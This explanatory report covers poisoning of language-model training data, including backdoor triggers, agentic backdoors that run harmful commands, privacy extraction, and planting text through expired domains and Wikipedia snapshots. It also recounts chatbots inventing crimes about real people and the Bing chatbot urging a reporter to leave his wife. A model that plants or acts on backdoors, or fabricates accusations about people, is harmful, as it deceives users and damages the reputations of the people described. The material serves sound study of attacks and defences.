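The method of fine-tuning mattered much more. Most of the results come from LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Sun and colleagues compared methods on three models, the poison succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA but only 4.7% when they adjusted every parameter. Part of that gap may arise because they updated the parameters in steps ten times smaller in full fine-tuning than with LoRA. Yan and colleagues found the opposite with Alpaca, where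 poisoning 1% of the data produced 44.5% negative answers about Biden after full fine-tuning and 33% with LoRA. The danger may therefore not come mainly from LoRA, which Bowen and colleagues also used.

### Poison that exposes private data

Poisoning can also threaten a person's privacy. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues poisoned training data to make it easier to tell whether the data included a particular person's record. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who learns that Dora's record was included also learns her diagnosis.

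*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to extract the contents of a record the attacker has never seen. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an assistant on its staff records, one of which contains Dora's social security number. The attacker knows the format of the records but not her number, and manages to add decoy records in the same format with other numbers in that field.

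A model normally learns what such numbers look like in general and gives many of them a similar probability. The attack makes the model worse at predicting the decoys, while ordinary training makes it better at predicting the true record. Only the true number is left with a high probability, which is easiest to achieve if the model memorises it. After the hospital releases the assistant, the attacker types the beginning of the record and lets the model complete it.

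The attacker does not need to guess a number close to the real one. The decoys can be random nine-digit numbers, which match the real number in fewer than one position on average.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested three settings. In the first, the attacker can change the training procedure. This made the extraction succeed up to 100% of the time for language models and up to 90% for models that also process images. The probability that a model would produce the secret rose from 0.01–0.04 to 0.7–0.92.

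In the second setting, the attacker can only add data, and designs it using gradient matching on a surrogate model of the same type. Success rates still reached 86% and 83%. The third setting is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. One dishonest participant could extract secrets held by an honest one, with success rates of up to 100% for language models and 86% for models that process images.

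These are the best results in each setting, not averages. The second setting is the most realistic for an outsider, but it still requires access to the training data of a model that handles confidential records. A disgruntled contractor might have that access, but a stranger on the web probably wouldn't.

The main defence Al Mamun and colleagues tested was differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. It prevented the poisoned models from writing out the secret number. But the researchers could still identify it by giving the model many candidate numbers and measuring how well each fitted compared with slightly different numbers. The true number stood out because similar numbers all fitted much worse. This method worked at privacy settings that kept the model useful, and noise strong enough to prevent it seriously damaged the model's performance.

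Differential privacy can still protect secrets despite that result. Apart from a small allowance, it guarantees that one record can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a secret by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000, so an attacker who starts with a billion equally likely numbers has at most about a one in 335,000 chance of picking the right one. The second attack can therefore succeed only if the privacy setting is much looser than this, the list of candidates is fairly short, or the secret appears in several records. It also requires a system that reveals how well a given text fits the model, which many public chatbots do not.

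A hospital that deleted social security numbers from its records before training would be safe from both versions of the attack, since the model could not memorise a number that was not in its training data.

### Famous names and obscure people

The extraction attack does not depend on the victim being well known. The experiments on slanted answers mostly used famous names, such as James Bond and Joe Biden, and *PoisonForge* used Michael Jackson. None tested a real person as obscure as Dora.

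In the closest test, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used three invented names, including "Marsha Mellow". Their attack increased the share of positive summaries by 22 to 28 percentage points for these names, compared with 28.5 for "Michael" and 8.4 for "David Attenborough". A model can evidently learn a slant towards an unfamiliar name. But results for other triggers, both common and rare, varied over much the same range, so the test does not show that unfamiliar names are easier targets. The test also used the version of the attack in which the attacker controls the training.

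Yan and colleagues suggest that a model is easier to steer on subjects that appear less often in its training data. With the same amount of poison, the share of negative answers about OpenAI, then a fairly new subject, rose from 6% to 72%, while the share about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. If they are right, Dora would be more vulnerable than Biden.

Sun and colleagues found signs of the opposite when they made models insert a fixed item. Items that are more common on the web tended to work better, although the team compared only four. Both findings could be true, because it may be easy to change what a model associates with an unfamiliar name but hard to make it mention that name unprompted.

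An obscure person also has less genuine material to offset the poison. When Yan and colleagues put 260 poisoned pairs about Biden in a model's training data, 44.5% of its answers about him were negative. Adding 520 pairs with fair answers about him cut that to 13%. Alpaca's original data contained only seven requests that mentioned Biden, and would almost certainly contain none about a small-town physiotherapist. A trainer could write a few hundred fair answers about a president, but not about every private person someone might want to smear.

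On the other hand, poison about Dora would be more conspicuous. In a collection of 52,000 questions, 52 about Dora Venn would look strange to anyone who counted the names, while 52 about Joe Biden would not. The attacker would also need a way to get the questions into the collection. Someone with a grudge against her is much more likely to be able to post comments on websites, which can end up in a model's pretraining data.

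## Getting planted text into web-scale training data, 2023 to 2026

Most studies of poisoning assume the attacker can already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could gain that access, and found two cheap ways to tamper with datasets that developers were already using.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

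Like DataComp CommonPool, LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, is published as a list of addresses and captions. Some addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption. At 2023 prices, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year.

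Older datasets contain more expired domains. Three in the study were collections of faces labelled with names, mostly of celebrities, and between 3.7% and 6.5% of their pictures were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M. To see whether anyone still downloaded such old datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and counted over 800 downloads in six months.

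The new owner of a domain can change the picture but not the caption, which turned out to be enough to poison a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained a particular word, such as "apple", and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. A CLIP model trained on this copy gave the picture the wrong label for six of the ten words they tried. In a second test, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat about 90% of the harmless pictures they targeted as unsafe. If the harmless picture were Dora Venn's portrait, any service that used the filter might block it. As in the earlier attack on CLIP by Carlini and Terzis, each success applies to only one exact picture.

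Attackers could also plant text through Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, because the site forbids crawling its live pages. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. A false sentence added shortly before the program reaches an article stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer deletes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot, and to between about 1% and 25% of articles in the other languages they studied. They ignored the blocks and speed limits that would probably prevent editing on that scale. But someone who wants to smear one person needs to edit only one article, so the danger is mainly to people well known enough to have one.

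They found no sign that anyone had used the expired domains for poisoning. In one dataset, a single domain had both a new owner and new pictures, and the owner was only showing advertisements.

Six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular downloading program. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures, and the check rejects those too. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original. LAION-400M's maintainers therefore made the check optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot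 for a day so that volunteers could correct it. They estimated that volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

### Which effects survive post-training

Poison in the pretraining data affects users only if its effect survives post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of which were poison. They then post-trained the models, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

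Zhang and colleagues tested four effects, and three survived. After a trigger phrase, some models answered every prompt with gibberish, even when only 0.001% of the data was poison. Another trigger made models repeat the text they had been given, which could expose confidential instructions. The effect that failed was meant to make models answer harmful requests, which they never learned to do, even before safety training. Zhang and colleagues think this behaviour takes more examples to learn because the model has to give a coherent answer.

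The remaining effect is the closest to a smear, because it needs no trigger. The poison favoured one side of 50 comparisons between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the wrong side of 50 factual comparisons. A few of these concerned historical people, for example the claim that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. The attack counted as successful on a new question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one:

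p(planted answer) > p(opposite answer).

After post-training, the poisoned models consistently preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did, but they had been trained on a very large amount of poisoned text. If the 100 million poisoned tokens were divided equally among the 100 comparisons, each comparison, such as whether Napoleon was older than Caesar, had about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words.

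### What 250 documents can do

Larger datasets should be harder to poison if an attacker needs a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

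Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Using 100 documents was not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered a rise of 50 noticeable, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200.

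In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. The study did not test whether either behaviour would survive realistic post-training, and it left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

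These results do not show that 250 documents can change how a model describes a person. The trigger was a phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so the clean documents did not train the model to respond to it differently, which is probably why adding more of them made so little difference. A false claim about a well-known person has to compete with everything else about them in the training data. Producing gibberish is also much simpler to learn than a new description of a person, which has to come up in answers to many differently worded questions.

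Experiments with false facts show a more gradual effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, a finished model with eight billion parameters, on documents stating 40 false facts. Its belief rate for those facts was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the increase came from the first 100 documents per fact.

An obscure person may be more vulnerable than these experiments suggest. *Layer of Truth* (2025), another study of false facts, measures the dose as the share of training statements about a fact that are false. By a similar measure, 250 false documents would make up about 2% of the training documents about a celebrity with 10,000 genuine ones, but 98% of those about Dora, who has five genuine pages. Her name is almost as rare as a trigger phrase, so the result for gibberish might apply better to her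 than to a celebrity. None of these studies tested an obscure person.

### From a web page to a trained model

Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data in the first place. The estimate by Graf and colleagues addresses this directly. With the 0.13% chance per page worked out earlier, placing 250 documents would take about

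250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts.

The 190,000 figure counts every page an attacker might try, but only about 6,500 of those would have a comment section. Only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, so an attacker who never registered anywhere would have to try over 800,000 pages. The estimate also doesn't account for moderators or spam blocking, and it relies on a single set of filters, while companies may use different ones.

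Still, 0.13% of all pages is a lot. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters Graf and colleagues used. However, they found that automatically placed advertisements almost never reach the training text, because they are usually in a separate frame that the crawler does not read.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the kind of gibberish used to plant triggers survived in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably remove most of the poison that worked with 250 documents but leave most false claims about Dora.

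To test whether such claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these into the pretraining data of five small models and then post-trained the models on clean examples. For new questions, they compared the probability the models gave to a statement favouring the chosen brand with the probability they gave to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the chosen brand than clean models of the same size did.

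| Parameters | 0.1% poison, after pretraining | 0.1% poison, after post-training | 0.001% poison, after pretraining | 0.001% poison, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

The number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share of the data here too, at least before post-training. Larger models are trained on more text, so the same share contains more poisoned tokens. With about 280,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.001% of its data, the 709-million-parameter model's preference rose by 11.1 points. The smallest model needed ten times that share to get a similar number of poisoned tokens, and its preference rose by 9.5 points.

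These doses are much larger than 250 comments. The comments in the inclusion estimate averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens. The smallest dose in the experiment was twice that, and it raised the smallest model's preference by only three points. The lowest dose for the largest model corresponds to roughly 10,000 comments, and getting those into the training data would take about eight million attempts. The figure of 190,000 attempts therefore applies to the gibberish trigger and is not an estimate of the attempts needed to change a model's opinion.

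### Why the studies disagree about post-training

Pretraining at the highest dose raised the largest model's preference for the chosen brand by 19.0 points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after post-training. None of the increase remained with the most natural-looking comments, which had no labels marking the question and the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to seven billion parameters, and saw no clear relationship with model size.

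The amount of post-training does not obviously explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used two rounds and Graf and colleagues used one. But the post-training examples came from different datasets, and one may have been better at removing the bias. Some of the variation between Graf's models may also be chance, because Graf's team tested three pairs of brands with 20 questions each, while Zhang's tested 100 comparisons.

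The results of a newer experiment point in the opposite direction from Graf's. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model run a harmful command in response to a trigger when it worked as an agent, a system that acts on a computer for its user. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the agent with a 0.6-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of requests. The figure rose to 52% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 93% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

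Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training can teach a model how to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger. A preference between brands may be easier to remove, because post-training often encourages balanced answers to comparisons. If that is the reason, a false fact about Dora could be more like the backdoor than the brand preference, since clean post-training examples would almost certainly not mention her licence. But this is speculation, and a backdoor that always produces the same command is very different from a belief. At a lower dose of 2,500 documents, a rarer trigger worked for only 1.4% of requests, which is another reason not to assume that 250 documents are always enough.

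### What tests on brands leave unknown about people

Graf and colleagues wrote false and damaging comments about public figures to test whether the comments would pass the filters. They had a language model reword the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but this did not significantly increase the share that passed. They did not train a model on the comments, so the study gives no evidence that planted accusations would change what a chatbot says about anyone.

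Researchers also measure a brand preference differently from an accusation. A clean model is close to undecided between Citroën and Renault, so a small change can make it favour either one. To repeat that Dora lost her licence, a model has to associate her name with a specific event and mention it in response to an ordinary question. Both Zhang's and Graf's main tests compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, which does not show how often a model would produce the planted answer on its own.

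In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick a capital. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. A model can evidently repeat a falsehood without relying on it much in other tasks.

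Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment is closer to an accusation, although it concerned unnamed people. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds and charged 24 with lighting them deliberately. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The model mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text.

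The model sometimes lost the number but still repeated the accusation. A smear against Dora might lose detail in the same way, with a dated claim about her licence becoming a vague statement that she had been in trouble, which would be harder for her to disprove. But the passages made up nearly 2% of the extra training text, a much higher share than anyone could expect in a web crawl.

Developers could test this more directly by planting harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at different doses and checking which ones survive to the finished product, as Zhang and colleagues propose. They could also add a few dozen pages about an invented person, such as a physiotherapist, including one false claim, and see what the chatbot says about her.

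### Defences based on where text comes from

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers prepare data, none of which they tested. The software that converts web pages to text could separate readers' comments from the main page, then delete them or filter them more strictly. This would block the route they studied, but would also remove useful discussion. It would not stop someone who published an accusation against Dora as an article on their own site.

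Developers could also use provenance, meaning where a text comes from, to give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Or they could compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. That would work best against a sudden campaign on old pages. But genuine comments also arrive after a page first appears, and if an attacker started early enough, the older copy would already contain the planted comments.

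Filters of this kind mainly force the attacker to make more attempts. If a new filter removed 90% of the planted comments that now get through, reaching 250 documents would take 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. Hu and colleagues warn that when a small number of documents is enough for an attack, a filter has to catch nearly all the planted text. For agents, they consider checking each command before it runs more practical. Checking a chatbot's statements about people is harder, because somebody has to know which ones are true.

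Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. Most pages with comments in Graf's sample used WordPress, so a change to its default settings could protect many of them at once.

Hashes do not protect Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted original to compare its pages with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that trainers could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to plant it on all of them. A similar rule for text might protect a celebrity fairly well, but it could make matters worse for Dora. Her entry in the official register may be the only page confirming that she still has her licence, and the rule would then exclude it.

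## False statements about real people in public chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Public chatbots have made false or hostile statements about many real people, and a few of those people have tried to find out why. They can rarely search the training data, so they usually have to infer the cause from timing, whether the answer recurs, and whether the chatbot could search the web.

### Two reporters who changed chatbots' answers

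In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at The New York Times, had a two-hour conversation with Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Roose recalls in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Sydney tried to break up his marriage. His account went viral, and many other publications wrote about it. According to Longreads, chatbots later responded to his name with disapproval and even hostility. Roose thinks they had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot.

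If Roose is right, training data led the models to produce negative statements about him without anyone poisoning it. A model trained on many articles about the episode, some of them critical of him, could pick up their tone, much as the models in the "spin" experiments did. This could happen without the chatbots seeing him as a threat, as Roose writes they did. A chatbot that searches the web could also have found the same articles while answering. Asking the same model about him with search turned off would help separate the two explanations.

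In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024), Roose described trying to improve his reputation by adding text to his website that visitors could not see but software could read. Chatbots' answers about him then changed. If the model itself had not changed, the new answers probably came from retrieval. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist whom Roose interviewed, described a slower route, in which text that a model memorizes in training is "memorialized in the language model". Roose's hidden text may also have reached later models through training, but the change he saw is not evidence that it did.

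In an experiment for the BBC in February 2026, Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), only Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. One hoax is too little evidence to conclude that Claude is generally harder to fool.

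The speed is strong evidence of retrieval. A company is unlikely to have crawled the article, trained a model on it and released that model within 24 hours, whereas a search engine only has to index the page. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for the subject, so his page had little competition.

Later events are also consistent with retrieval. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her first, but a chatbot still named Germain. Interviewed for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that his claim had more support online by then because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. On 25 February, a commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog posted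 an answer from another chatbot, Grok, which called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and said he had made the claim up. The answer had apparently changed as the information online changed. The title of Schneier's post, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), is therefore misleading, at least for the first few days. Models trained later may well learn the story from the news coverage, as Roose believes happened in his case.

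Companies use the same trick to sell things. Germain mentions a study which found that when ChatGPT is asked for the best product of some kind, about 44% of the time it cites a blog post in which a company ranks itself first. He also found a chatbot repeating a fake study's claims about a medical product. The manufacturer had put the study online.

### Accusations that nobody is known to have planted

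The best evidence about the cause of a false accusation comes from a lawsuit that made the chat logs available. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington's attorney general. He first pasted sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. Then he started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link. It replied that it could not open links, but later in the conversation it produced a summary that falsely described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation.

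OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) contains enough detail to rule out most other explanations. The model had no internet connection, so retrieval could not have been the cause. Its training data included little about events after 2021, and the foundation had filed the complaint that same day. Somebody could in theory have planted an older accusation against Walters, but a planted claim should have come up again, and there is no evidence that Walters and Riehl ever reproduced the answer when they tried. The model almost certainly made up a summary of a document it could not access, and Walters's name may have appeared because he was a spokesperson for the foundation.

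Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court found that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and that he had admitted suffering no actual damages. In *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese article on such disputes, 報新聞 found no reports of an appeal as of 15 November 2026.

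Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, is much more like Dora Venn. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill the third. It said he was serving 21 years in prison. He has never been accused of any crime, according to noyb (2025), a European privacy organization that filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. But the answer correctly stated that he has three sons and comes from Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between the sons was close to the real one.

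The accusation could have been planted, but noyb checked newspaper archives and other sources and found no basis for it, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. It seems more likely that ChatGPT made it up, though that doesn't fully explain the correct details. Those might have come from the training data, something Holmen had typed earlier, or luck. The Decoder reports that he had already asked about his brother in the same conversation, and that noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. Noyb told the magazine that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was off and that other accounts could reproduce the answer, but gave no evidence for the second claim. The Decoder tried five chatbots and could not reproduce it. The full conversation would show what Holmen had revealed. If OpenAI still has that version of the model,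 it could also ask the question a few hundred times in new conversations and count how often the accusation comes up.

OpenAI first sent Holmen a standard reply. After noyb complained, the company said it was reviewing the case and looking for ways to make its models more accurate. Norway's authority does not seem to have published a decision by late 2026.

The cause of the false statements is hardest to establish in two lawsuits by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias and false output. In October he sued Google over 22 statements its AI tools had made in about nine weeks, including that he had sexually assaulted several women and shot a man in the leg. Google replied that he had deliberately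 misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled, as Brittain reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (2025).

Most of the 22 statements look invented. They vary, they include accusations by an ex-wife who does not exist, and Starbuck alleges that the sources were made up too. But the claim about the Capitol riot appears four times, and Meta's chatbot had also made it. Models from both companies could have learned it from the same web pages, or it could be an easy wrong guess about a conservative activist. Google's tools could also have picked it up from news reports about the Meta lawsuit, which had mentioned him and the riot together several months earlier. Google could test these explanations with its logs and training data.

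Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its models. He says that Google's AI admitted this, and also admitted making false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up. In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At that stage a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so she treated the AI's account as a possibility to investigate later. The "admission" is close to worthless as evidence of what caused the false statements, since a language model can make up a confession as easily as it can make up details of someone's life.

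Some false accusations probably arise when a model confuses who did what in a true article. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as having been imprisoned for a bribery scandal he had exposed. He threatened to sue but never did. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom a chatbot presented as a criminal by mixing him up with the cases he covered. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts nine such lawsuits in US courts by June 2026. One case it describes involves a system that merged documents about two men with similar names.

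Systems that retrieve sources can also make false statements about people. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series "Black Bird", is suing Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), one overview credited Wikipedia, but Keene's complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The system may have confused him with the convicted man in the same story. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and in October Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the false answers were still appearing. If Keene is right about the Wikipedia article, a chatbot can cite a source for an accusation that the source doesn't contain.

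### Whether anyone has poisoned a model against a private person

None of these cases is a confirmed attack on training data. Roose and Germain planted text about themselves and wrote about it openly, and the text probably influenced the chatbots through retrieval. In the cases of Holmen, Walters and Starbuck, nobody has identified anyone who planted the accusations.

This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The victim first has to learn of the false answer, and Holmen found his only because he asked about himself. The answer then has to look different from an ordinary hallucination, which it usually won't. Even if the victim suspects poisoning, the planted pages may have disappeared in the months between the crawl and the model's release, and the trainer probably won't let an outsider search the data. Suppose that 50 people had been attacked, and that each attack had a 1% chance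 of being discovered and proved. The chance of seeing no confirmed case would still be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The 1% is only a guess, but the true figure could easily be lower.

There are better reasons to think that attacks on training data are uncommon. Publishing a page for chatbots to find is easier, and the attacker can see within a day or so whether it worked, as Germain did. Someone who poisons training data has to wait for the next model and may never find out. The companies being sued also have some incentive to blame an outsider, and they have the data to look for one, but OpenAI blamed the model's tendency to make things up and Google blamed Starbuck's prompts. However, a company might not want to tell a court that strangers can tamper with its training data, so this argument is weak too.

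### What a right to correction can achieve

European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. Noyb wants Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the accusation against Holmen and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate answers about him. Noyb also suggests a fine.

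Deleting the saved conversation is easy, but the model contains no file on Holmen that someone could correct. If the model invented the murders, there may be no false document to remove from the training data either, because the parameters made that story a likely way to continue an answer about an unfamiliar Norwegian name. Dawn (2025) quotes noyb's view that the false information "still remains in the system", but this is hard to verify and may not be quite accurate. A better test of whether OpenAI has corrected the problem would be to ask about Holmen in different ways, with web search off, and count how often the accusation appears.

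OpenAI can also block certain questions or answers. In 2024, when noyb complained about a wrong date of birth, the company replied that it could not correct such data but could block certain prompts. A block might stop the false claim that Dora lost her licence, but it could also stop patients from finding out where she works. A block on her name alone would affect everyone else called Dora Venn.

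Web search often hides the problem. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could look him up. But search protects him only when the chatbot uses it and finds something reliable. It also makes him depend on search results, which Germain was able to manipulate with a single article.

If planted pages did cause the accusation, the trainer can delete them before training the next model. This is probably the most useful result a right to erasure can achieve, as long as the trainer finds nearly all the copies. To correct the current model, the trainer would have to rely on fine-tuning or unlearning, which often fails to remove targeted poison.

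Asking for a correction can help a plaintiff in court. Walters could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Starbuck had complained to Google publicly in 2023 and sent its legal department two letters before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams accepted that ignoring such warnings could help show that Google knew its tools were making false statements about him. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but she found no binding precedent requiring this at such an early stage.

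A German court went further in 2026 and held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. It treated the overviews as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check the facts themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). Google said in June that it would appeal. If the ruling stands and other courts apply it to individuals, Dora would not have to prove where a false accusation came from before demanding that Google stop repeating it.

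## Detecting targeted manipulation in large models, 2024 to 2026

The German ruling gives companies a good reason to find planted accusations before the public does. Researchers acting as the trainer have defeated the best-known cloaks for faces, art and voices, but an accusation planted against Dora Venn is harder to find than a cloak for several reasons.

### What the defeat of cloaking implies

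Neither Dora nor a stranger who wants to smear her can change the scraped copy of what they posted, whether it is her cloaked portrait or his false comment. The trainer can examine that copy years later, with tools that did not exist when it was posted. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the finished model.

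However, cloaked training data still contains the right answer. Dora's patients must be able to recognise her in a cloaked portrait, so her face is still in the pixels, and her name is in the caption. A recogniser that processes images more as people do will therefore identify her more reliably, which is why an oblivious trainer could defeat cloaks just by waiting for better models. By contrast, a comment falsely saying that Dora lost her licence contains no trace of the truth. A better language model will interpret the comment more accurately and may need fewer copies to learn it, so waiting helps only if newer models also get better at judging sources.

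People can also check a face match by eye. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that police could run an accurate recogniser and a cloak-resistant one side by side, then look at both matches. An employee who saw two conflicting answers about Dora's licence would have to contact the register to find out which was correct.

The trainer keeps this advantage if the stranger posts subtly altered pictures of Dora under Dora's name, because those are technically the same as cloaked pictures.

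Trainers could also download the cloaking tools and make as many examples as they needed to train a detector. An attacker is unlikely to publish a tool and doesn't need one, because a smear can consist of ordinary sentences with no added pattern for a detector to learn. Even if the attacker explained exactly what he had done, this would help the trainer only if he identified the pages or the victim.

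The third advantage was that one clean picture of Dora could defeat any number of cloaked ones. A language model, however, learns from all the text about her, so one accurate page does not cancel 50 false ones. Giving the official register more weight would help against a false claim about her licence, but not against a false accusation of a crime, because no register lists people who have never committed one.

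Trainers also did not have to know who was using cloaks, because an extractor unaffected by cloaks works for every user at once. Some defences against smears, such as stricter comment filters, are similarly general, but trainers have to fact-check claims one person at a time.

Delay also costs more. A company that finally defeats Dora's cloak can identify her from then on, and has lost little by waiting. A company that finally finds a smear cannot undo what patients have already read. If it had a 20% chance of finding the smear in each generation of its model, an average of

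0.8 / 0.2 = 4

generations would repeat the claim first. In the repeated game of cloaking, a 20% chance per generation was enough to make the trainer the likely winner in the end.

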